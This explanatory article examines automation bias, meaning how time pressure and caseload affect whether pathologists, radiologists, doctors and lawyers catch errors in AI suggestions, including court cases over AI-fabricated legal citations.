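A department that clears its backlog may likewise keep working as fast as it did during the backlog. But Swaroop and colleagues observed people for about twenty minutes, and nobody told the participants that their employer wanted them to slow down again.

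Participants who agreed with more of the AI's mistakes in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In the smaller experiment, though, behaviour in a timed first shift predicted behaviour in the remaining three, but behaviour in an untimed first shift did not. The untimed comparison included only 41 people, so it may have been too small to detect a link. If the result holds up, a firm that tries out a drafting tool on staff with time to spare will learn little about which of them will over-rely on it when time is short. Swaroop and colleagues found only marginal correlations between personality questionnaire results and overreliance.

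### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach's experiment is the closest of these to professional work. Its 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, a routine judgement that helps laboratories decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing. Each person first assessed 20 images alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

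The AI was a real system that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. It still helped on average. Without it, the pathologists' typical estimate was off by 13.6 percentage points when they had time and 15.3 points when they hurried. With it, the figures were 11.7 and 12.2, so hurried pathologists with the AI were slightly more accurate than unhurried pathologists without it.

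Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. For example, suppose a sample contains 35% tumour cells. A pathologist who estimated 30% alone, then saw the AI's estimate of 15% and settled on 20%, would have replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one.

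People switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and from wrong to right in 29. These negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments under each condition.

Equal counts are weak evidence that pressure has no effect. With so few cases, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction, more than half of the 7% rate. The 7% is also a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among the cases in which a negative consultation was possible. But no comparison group took a second look without the AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

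When people abandoned their own judgements, their final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. The estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 negative consultations without a countdown, and by 27.8 in the 19 with one. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, they give only descriptive figures for severity, and the errors varied widely within each group. If the 38 cases are independent, the gap of 8.4 points is only about 1.35 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. A larger experiment would be needed to establish the effect on severity.

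The evidence on reliance is firmer, since it draws on nearly all the assessments. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). A statistical model of the final estimates showed a similar shift. Without the countdown, the pathologist's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

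The reliance score is a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 20%. If she settles on 30%, the weight of advice and the reliance score are both 0.5. If she settles on 50%, the weight of advice is −0.5, which shows that she moved away from the AI's estimate. But the reliance score is 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards it.

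Any change of mind therefore adds to the score, including changes that have nothing to do with the AI. People who hurry probably give more erratic estimates, and the unaided errors did grow under the countdown. Part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 could come from this noise. Erratic first estimates could also cause the statistical model to give them less weight and the AI more. A pathologist who knows her ten-second estimate is shaky also has good reason to lean more on a second opinion. The rise alone does not show that pressure made anyone's judgement worse.

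In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a companion paper that appears to analyse the same experiment, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that pathologists followed the AI more when it agreed with their own mistaken first estimates. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this pattern, but it weakened, although overall reliance on the AI rose. One reading is that people in a hurry accept the advice as given and spend less effort comparing it with their own judgment.

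### Tasks that take minutes

Experiments with longer tasks are more relevant to a lawyer checking a brief, who does not face a ten-second countdown. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 online volunteers to play a city councillor. In the scenario, a company that has polluted the town's water offers to deal with the damage if the council drops its lawsuits. Each participant had seven documents of mixed quality, including a leaked company estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and had to write an essay justifying a decision.

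Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay based on a set of documents. Some could ask a chatbot about the documents throughout the task, others only during the first or last third, and the rest not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how far to trust them, and lost points for mistakes.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
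|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who started with the chatbot wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes, while people who started without it wrote the best essays when they had 30. Zhi and colleagues call this a reversal, but the statistical support for it is uneven. With 10 minutes, both groups that started with the chatbot clearly beat the group that got it late, but neither clearly beat the group without it. The late group had the chatbot for only about the last three minutes, and many of them could not use it effectively. With 30 minutes, the differences between the groups were only a trend.

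The groups differed much more clearly in how much they gained from the extra 20 minutes. People without the chatbot gained 3.01 points from the longer limit, and those who got it late gained 3.91. People who had it throughout gained 1.22, and those who had it only at the start gained about 0.7. With more time, people who started alone also came up with an average of about two more valid arguments that did not appear in the chatbot's replies, while people who started with the chatbot added almost none. Those who had it only in the first third hardly added to what it had given them, even though they then had 20 minutes to work alone.

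Giving an associate an extra afternoon to check a machine-written brief may help less than the partner expects, because the associate already has a set of arguments and may not look for others. With 30 minutes, participants who had the chatbot throughout also correctly judged the trustworthiness of fewer documents than people without it (34.0% against 44.3%), and they remembered less of what the documents said. They rated their own critical thinking about as highly as other participants rated theirs, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

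In their own trials, Zhi and colleagues found no case in which the chatbot misstated a document. Their experiment therefore shows how an early suggestion can narrow a person's thinking when the suggestion is accurate. It did not test whether the same people would accept wrong suggestions, or how many errors they would catch.

In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) had 109 people answer 16 clinical questions from memory, then answer them again using a search engine for medical literature. Most were final-year medical students, but the group also included 16 physicians and eight nurses. They had three, six or nine minutes to search for each answer. A doctor who wants to check an automated suggestion may well use the same kind of search, but the study is not direct evidence about deference because the software made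 no recommendation.

With the search engine, participants answered 64.7% of questions correctly under low time pressure and 41.0% under high time pressure. The researchers grouped the answers by how much time pressure participants said they had felt, whether the limit was nine minutes or three, so the gap is not simply the effect of a shorter search. A person who has searched in vain for nine minutes is likely to say that she needed more time, and is also likely to get the question wrong. Some of the gap therefore reflects how hard a question was for that person. When participants answered from memory, before there was any time limit, they had already done slightly worse on the questions that later felt rushed (30.7% correct against 36.1%).

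Searching helped less when people felt rushed, raising the share of correct answers by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 28.6 when they did not. Rushed people also changed right answers to wrong ones more often. Van der Vegt and colleagues attribute this to the search misdirecting people who had too little time to use it well. A rushed check can therefore do harm, for instance when a doctor reads one abstract, misses the paper that contradicts it and drops a correct diagnosis.

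### Countdowns and caseloads

Nearly all these experiments limit the time for a single decision, whereas most professionals who sign off on automated work are under pressure from the whole day's workload. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge of their own study that pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases, and that a fixed countdown may not reproduce how people behave under that pressure.

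People who manage their own time could catch more errors than people working against a countdown, or fewer. A ten-second countdown sets the same limit for every item, including the ones that need the most time, so people can't choose how to divide their time or order their work. A pathologist with 80 slides to read can hurry through the plain ones and save time for the few that worry her, which should help her catch more errors. But she can also put off the hard ones until she is tired, or stop checking a whole category of slides because it has never caused trouble.

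Swaroop's puzzles come closest to a caseload, because participants had to finish as many as they could in a shift, and overrunning on one puzzle left less time for the others. The published averages allow a rough estimate for a 20-minute shift. An advice-first participant without timers, averaging 76 seconds per puzzle, would finish about 16 puzzles. About six would come with a poor recommendation, and she would agree with two or three of those. An advice-first participant with timers, averaging 41 seconds per puzzle, would finish about 29. Nearly 12 would come with a poor recommendation, and she would agree with about seven of those. The participant with timers would score only 3 points lower per puzzle, but she would agree with more than two and a half times as many poor recommendations in the same time.

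The aids in these experiments were also wrong far more often than most employers would accept. The luggage aid was wrong on 15% of bags, and the puzzle AI gave a poor recommendation 40% of the time. With so many mistakes and such short sessions, participants had little chance to become complacent, which suggests that the experiments understate deference in the workplace. But they could also overstate it, because online volunteers risk almost nothing by accepting a bad answer, whereas a pathologist may have to explain one to a patient's family.

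Professionals may respond to pressure differently from volunteers in other ways too. In Rosbach's experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience. Other things being equal, the most experienced group would therefore rely on it about 0.18 less than the least experienced, a difference three times the effect of the countdown. Results from novices may therefore exaggerate how much a senior specialist defers, though confidence complicates this. Pathologists who felt surer of their answers when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt surer when working with it relied on it more.

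None of the experiments used a legal or engineering task, so their results apply to a lawyer's brief or a batch of code only to the extent that reading a document resembles searching an image or solving a puzzle. To measure the effect of caseload, researchers would have to randomly assign qualified staff to different daily quotas for weeks and count how many of the software's errors each group let through. None of these experiments did that, so the size of the caseload effect, which matters most to a hospital or law firm setting a target, is still unknown.

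## Checking a diagnosis, scan reading or prescription

A doctor can only check a suggestion against something the software did not supply. For a scan reading, that is the image. For a diagnosis, it is the patient's history, examination and test results, and for a prescription it is the patient's record and a drug reference. All of these are usually on the same screen or a click away, so the main obstacle is finding time to go through them.

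Clinicians need far longer to check that software has missed nothing than to check a warning it has given. If it marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at that spot, but if it marks nothing, she has to search every view of both breasts, as she would have without it. Likewise, a doctor who gets a warning about two medicines can look up that pair. If no warning appears for a patient on eight medicines, the doctor has to check 28 pairs, as well as each medicine against the patient's conditions and allergies.

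### Looking at the scan again

A radiologist checks a scan reading by searching the image herself and deciding what she would have reported. This is quick with a mammogram. In a Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, double reading took an average of 21 seconds from when the images appeared to the decision. An earlier study they cite measured 63 seconds. Further tests reveal a false alarm fairly soon, but a missed cancer may stay hidden until the woman notices a lump or comes to her next screening, which in Sweden is two years later.

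In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the suggested reading is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

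| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced ones averaged more than 15 years, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when they received one.

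The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% compares readings given right suggestions with readings given wrong ones, so it doesn't measure the harm wrong suggestions do relative to unaided reading. Right suggestions probably lifted the first figure above what these radiologists would have scored alone. They weren't just copying, since they rejected a correct grade about one time in five. The fake system was right on 70% of the 40 test mammograms. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on about 62% of them and the very experienced on about 71%. The inexperienced group would therefore have scored higher by copying every suggestion, and the very experienced group did only slightly better than copying.

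The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens, because a 30% error rate is far above that of any system a hospital would keep and no patient depended on the answers. Experts seemed less affected in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times, though with so few readings the study could have missed a modest effect on them.

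### Cancers that the software did not mark

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had three breast radiologists read real screening mammograms from 758 women, half of whom turned out to have cancer, and read them again six weeks later with marks and scores from a commercial AI system. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed. They also wrongly recalled fewer healthy women, 53 instead of 124, and double reading took 13 seconds instead of 21.

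Some of those 39 losses would have happened on any second reading, but no group reread the images without the AI, so the number is unknown. Ordinary inconsistency would also have produced gains, however, so a net loss of 23 cancers is hard to attribute to chance. The unusual mix of cases probably explains part of the loss. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, while the radiologists had apparently noticed that this set contained many cancers and become more suspicious. The AI's readings moved them back towards its higher threshold for flagging cancer. This effect would be smaller in ordinary screening, where radiologists would be less suspicious to begin with.

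After seeing the AI's results, the radiologists dropped 168 suspicions, 57 of them in women with cancer, and raised only six new ones. They dropped suspicions based on vague signs most readily. The two radiologists who shared the first reading dropped 29 of 100 suspicions based on architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of the tissue, and 23 of those 29 women were healthy. They dropped only 8 of 100 suspicions based on calcifications, which are small bright specks, but five of those eight women had cancer. A radiologist therefore has good reason to look again before dropping a definite finding because the software did not mark it.

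*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) focused on cases the AI got wrong. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then with a commercial AI, while a camera tracked their eyes. The AI had missed 14 cancers in the set. Readers typically caught 71% of those cancers alone and 39% with the AI.

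The same readers did better with the AI even on 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, clearing 39% with it and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these images. Six of the ten readers wrongly suspected cancer when they read it without the AI, and two did when they saw the AI's three marks. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

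The eye-tracking results suggest that readers searched a little less when the AI had missed the cancer. Their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47, or about one fewer every half minute. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to this reduced search. But the change is small compared with the loss of nearly half the detections, so some readers may well have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it.

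Readers also spent less time on unmarked mammograms, a median of 25 seconds compared with 34 seconds for those with four or more marks. An output target would push them to spend even less time on unmarked images, because that is where they can most easily save it. Hall notes that the readers had little previous experience of working with AI, so the study cannot show whether they would learn to distrust an unmarked image or come to rely on it more.

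### Why explanations did not rescue accuracy

One proposed remedy is to have the software show its reasons, so that a doctor can spot bad ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a systematically biased model, which made consistent errors for certain kinds of patient.

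| Help given | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations reduced that loss by 2.2 points, a difference small enough to be chance. They raised accuracy by almost as much, 1.5 points, when the model was sound, so they did little to help clinicians tell a bad prediction from a good one.

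The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray where the model found its evidence. A doctor still has to know whether those parts matter for the diagnosis, and one who knows that could probably have read the X-ray without help. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that such explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, that different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation may raise trust whether or not the prediction is right. Two-thirds of the clinicians also did not know that an AI model could be biased against particular groups of patients, so they had no reason to look for such bias.

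This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking easier. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. A summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that, among six radiologists at one centre, highlighting roughly halved automation bias, from 36.1% of deliberately misleading cases to about 17%. Highlighting may work better when a doctor has to judge whether one spot is a tumour than when they must weigh an X-ray against a whole medical history.

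### Testing a diagnosis from a language model

A diagnosis from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually comes with written reasoning. The same system produced both, so a doctor can't check the diagnosis just by reading the reasoning and finding it sensible. She has to go back to the patient's findings and ask which of them the diagnosis doesn't explain, what else could account for them, and which alternative would be most dangerous to miss. If the model also proposes a treatment, she has to look it up in a guideline.

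*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an older model. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, in a patient with HIV. The plan was detailed, well organised and mostly conventional, but it recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks, although a randomised trial had found that more patients died when treatment began that early. When asked to assess the plan, GPT-4 judged it favourably and cited World Health Organization guidelines that advise against early HIV treatment. It gave the right answer only after the researchers named the trial.

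Current models are much better, but the example still shows what makes a source independent. A second model can repeat the same mistake because it may have learned from the same texts. A doctor who opened the guideline itself, rather than relying on the citation, would have found the error in a minute or two. Otherwise, the error might have shown only when the patient got worse, and the doctors could easily have blamed the disease in someone so ill.

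Checking a whole diagnosis takes much longer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without GPT-4. Those with the model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that could be due to chance. Their scores were also close, at 76% and 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

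Nobody knows why the doctors gained so little from a model that far outperformed them, because the trial did not measure it. They may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises another possibility, that judging a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who cannot solve a case cannot easily tell whether the model has solved it. If so, the nine minutes these doctors spent on each case is a fair guide to how long a proper check takes, which leaves little time for anything else in a ten-minute appointment.

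### The trial with planted errors

Those doctors made too little use of good advice. A later trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested how doctors respond to bad advice. The trial's 44 doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. The assessors who marked the answers did not know which doctors had received the faulty suggestions.

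Doctors who received flawed suggestions on three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower. If that figure averages all six cases, and scores on the three with sound suggestions were unaffected, the drop on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it did not test whether training helps. Training may have done nothing, or it may have prevented an even larger drop. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the published trial. In a group this small, six people could shift the result noticeably.

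Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a more basic objection, that the trial shows how wrong information affects a diagnosis, whatever its source. A doctor who reads the same error in a textbook, or hears it from a senior colleague, might be misled just as badly. If so, the result does not depend on automation, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

The trial cannot separate the effect of wrong information from that of trust in the machine, because everyone's advice came from the same kind of source. Researchers would have to give two groups of doctors identical wrong advice, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague, and give a third group no advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors score 75% with no advice, 60% with wrong advice from a colleague and 55% with the same advice from an AI. Wrong information would then account for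 15 points of the 20-point loss with AI advice, and trust in the machine for the other five.

A group with no advice also helps separate the harm of bad suggestions from the benefit of good ones. Qazi's comparison group received good suggestions, which may have raised its scores, so part of the 14-point gap could be due to that help rather than to the errors shown to the other doctors.

Gaube and colleagues have made part of this comparison. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they gave doctors the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. That supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. It would also mean that doctors need the habit of verifying advice from any source, rather than warnings about AI in particular.

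But a label is only one difference between a machine and a colleague. A doctor may ask a colleague about two cases a week, whereas software can offer an opinion on every patient, in the same confident prose whether it is right or wrong. The doctor can also ask a colleague how sure she is, and usually knows her reputation. Even if a wrong suggestion does the same damage from either source, the software may make many more of them. An experiment with six cases cannot measure that. Qazi, Ali and colleagues have since run a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), to test whether warning cues reduce the effect of wrong suggestions.

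### Alerts and drafted notes

A prescribing alert should be the easiest of these suggestions to check, because it contains one specific claim that a prescriber can look up in a drug reference. Lyell and colleagues told their students to believe the reference whenever it conflicted with an alert.

Even so, the students followed most of the false warnings and missed most of the dangers that the software did not flag. A pharmacist had rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

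Students typed a reason when they overrode an alert, and these reasons show the difference between checking a warning and guessing. Many who correctly dismissed a false warning had consulted the reference, and one wrote that it listed no such interaction. Some who wrongly dismissed a true warning wrote that this was the patient's usual dose, or named the condition the medicine was for. Both statements may have been accurate, but neither rules out the danger to the patient described in the warning.

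Opening the reference is not enough either. The doctor also has to compare the entry with the patient's details, and people can read an entry without taking it in. For example, a doctor might open the entry for a painkiller, see a page of familiar cautions, and close it without comparing the line about kidney disease with the patient's latest blood test. Lyell's error counts combine students who opened the reference with those who did not, so we cannot tell from them how common this was in prescribing.

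Prescribing alerts have been in use for years, but notes written by software are newer. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the record, and similar tools draft replies to patients' messages. A doctor can check a reply against the patient's chart, but she has to check a consultation note mainly against her own memory, along with the recording if the clinic keeps it. Her memory of the conversation is good for the first few minutes but poor by evening. If she signs twenty notes at six o'clock, the first may describe a conversation she had nine hours earlier, and she has seen nineteen other patients since.

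A doctor checking an automated note will probably notice a sentence that is plainly false. She is less likely to notice that the note leaves out the chest pain the patient mentioned on the way out, because nothing on the page reminds her of it. Reading each note before calling in the next patient would help, but it takes a minute from the next appointment. An error she misses enters the record, where later doctors may treat it as something she observed, and it may not be discovered until one of them acts on it.

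### Results from working clinics

The largest study from routine care is much more encouraging than the experiments. The MASAI trial (summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, when missed ones tend to appear, were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

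This does not contradict Taib's results. If an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, a 32-point drop in how often readers catch those 10 means about three more missed cancers. Better detection of the other 90 can easily make up for that. In an eye-tracking study that RSNA (2025) describes, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and focused more on suspicious areas. The programme may therefore find more cancers overall even while its radiologists defer to the AI and miss some women's cancers that they would have found alone.

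Software that marks suspicious growths during colonoscopy has a similar benefit and may also weaken doctors' skills. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Different patients or seasonal changes might explain that fall. If it reflects fading skill, as Bainbridge would have expected, using the software made doctors less able to check it.

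Tools that sort patients by urgency leave the doctor even less to check. In a stroke trial, automated detection of blocked arteries, combined with group messaging, brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes, but the trial was not designed to count wrong alerts. Hundreds of hospitals had been using an American model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers examined more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who carefully investigated every alert would have learned that most were false, but not how many septic patients had never triggered one.

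Schwartz and colleagues cite a rare estimate of how often doctors accept wrong automated readings in practice. Software had misread electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. This implies that they caught around 75% of the errors, far more than Dratsch's radiologists or Lyell's students did. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the gap is a reason not to assume that laboratory rates apply on hospital wards.

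*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The paper describes this as compelling evidence against direct adoption, but the evidence is weaker than that. If the chatbot was usually right, a doctor who copied its assessment and one who reached the same view alone would write similar notes. To find out whether doctors were checking, the researchers would have needed to look at the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

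An editorial published with Jabbour's study predicted that ordinary time pressure would make such errors worse, but neither Jabbour's written cases nor the clinic results above compare how often clinicians caught wrong suggestions on busy and quiet days. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, found no experiments that had given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live ultrasound scan.

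Hospitals can count how often doctors override alerts, and could compare that rate with how busy each shift was. Suppose doctors override 10% of alerts on quiet nights and 2% on busy ones. The doctors may be accepting wrong alerts on busy nights because they are rushed, or those nights may bring sicker patients, for whom more alerts are right. The hospital can tell which only by reviewing a sample of accepted alerts, patient by patient, to see how many were wrong.

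## Checking a legal draft and its citations

A lawyer checks the citations in a draft against published court decisions. A US citation such as "Berg v. Symons, 393 F. Supp. 2d 525 (S.D. Tex. 2005)" gives the parties' names, the volume and page where the decision begins, the court and the year, so anyone with a legal database can look it up. Invented citations should therefore be among the easiest software errors to catch, yet lawyers keep filing them. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), the best-known early case, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 sanction over a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. Many similar orders have followed, and some describe in detail how a lawyer signed a brief without checking it.

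### Four checks for each citation

The lawyer first checks whether the decision exists. She should look up the volume and page and compare every part of the citation, because a search for the parties' names can mislead her. In *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* (US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, 2025), a lawyer's brief cited *Berg v. Symons* as a Minnesota decision on tax returns. A real case of that name is in the same volume, but it starts on another page, comes from Texas and does not involve tax returns. The brief's citation to *Perry v. City of Indianapolis* combined the docket number of a lawsuit between other parties with the database number of a New York decision of the same date.

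If the draft quotes the decision, she opens the decision and searches for a few consecutive words of the quotation. Then she reads the cited pages and enough of the rest to know what the court decided and whether that supports the draft's point. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, quotes a Florida ruling on an urgent motion in which some citations were invented, some led to decisions without the quoted words, and some had nothing to do with the point.

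Last, she checks whether the decision is still good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has overturned it. Lawyers do this with a citator, an index of the later decisions that mention a case. The two main US legal databases, Lexis and Westlaw, each have one built in. A warning in the citator may concern a different part of the decision from the one the draft cites, so she also has to read the later case.

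The times in this table are rough estimates for one citation.

| Check | What the lawyer does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Looks up the volume and page, and compares names, court and year | 20 seconds |
| The quotation is in it | Searches the text of the decision | 1 minute |
| It supports the point | Reads the cited pages and enough of the rest | 5 minutes to an hour |
| It is still good law | Runs the citator and reads any later case it flags | 2 minutes, or longer if there is a warning |

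Suppose the lawyer with five hours left has cited thirty cases in her brief. Looking them all up, searching for the quotations and running the citator takes 100 minutes. If reading a case to check that it supports her point takes 20 minutes on average, she can read only ten of the thirty in the remaining 200 minutes. A hurried lawyer is therefore most likely to skip this check. She should start with the decisions her argument depends on, then read any that come from an unexpected court. For example, she should be suspicious of a federal case from Washington, DC, cited for a point of New York state law, even before she reads it.

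She also has to check the version she files. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* describes a lawyer who said he had taken his citations from Westlaw and then pasted the draft into ChatGPT to improve the writing. ChatGPT changed some of the citations and added others, and he did not check them again.

### When a real case does not support the point

Looking up a citation exposes an invented case, but a real case cited for the wrong point can pass every quick check, because it exists, may contain the quoted words and may still be good law. For example, a draft might say that employers must give a month's notice and quote a decision containing exactly those words, when the court was summarising an argument that it rejected two pages later. A lawyer who searches for the quotation will find it and move on, more confident in a citation that doesn't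 support the draft's claim.

Whether a case supports a point is also a matter of degree. Lawyers routinely stretch old decisions to cover new facts, so an opponent who notices that a cited case fits poorly may take it for ordinary advocacy, an allowance nobody would make for a case that doesn't exist.

In a letter to a bankruptcy judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), the large New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell said that an emergency motion it had filed nine days earlier contained AI hallucinations and other errors. The firm listed corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion, many of them to citations of real decisions. The motion had quoted one court as saying that the defendants' conduct "obscured the disposition of estate assets". In the corrected version, the conduct only gave "cause for concern" that assets might be moved or concealed. The motion had described another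 court as granting discovery, but the corrected version says that the service of a subpoena was proper. Anyone who looked up either case would have found a real decision on roughly the right subject.

The firm had the safeguards one would recommend. Before they can use AI tools, its lawyers must complete two training modules, in which they are told to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also has a separate citation review. But for this motion, the lawyers did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review missed the errors, which the opposing law firm found.

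Sullivan & Cromwell did not blame the urgency of the motion, and said that some of the errors seemed to come wholly or partly from people. When the firm reviewed its other filings in the case, it also found slips that it did not attribute to AI, such as wrong page and paragraph numbers. Slips like these may be part of why reviewers miss serious errors. A reviewer who sees harmless ones in every draft will probably correct a wrong page number and move on, even when the number is wrong because nobody opened the case.

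### How the errors got through

The fullest account of a lawyer using more software instead of reading the cases he cited comes from Judge Katherine Polk Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark dispute in New York. In June 2025, Affable Avenue's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had given up one research subscription because of the cost. He could use Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, and said he did so for large cases when he had more time, but that he "didn't have the time" for this brief. He found cases through Google and an AI-assisted research tool, then had AI programs review the brief three times. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

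He had no more reason to trust the reviewing programs than to trust the draft, although three reviews may have felt thorough. He suggested that the automated review had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe this. If it had been true, relying on the reviews would have been even worse, because each one would have produced a new draft that nobody had checked.

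A co-defendant's lawyer noticed the errors within two days. He listed at least thirteen invented cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them. Affable's lawyer asked him to check the corrected brief, but he refused. When the judge demanded an explanation, Affable's lawyer submitted a response that quoted an article about an earlier decision as if the words came from the decision itself. He then submitted a proposed reply brief citing "Himmelstein v. Comcast", a case that did not exist.

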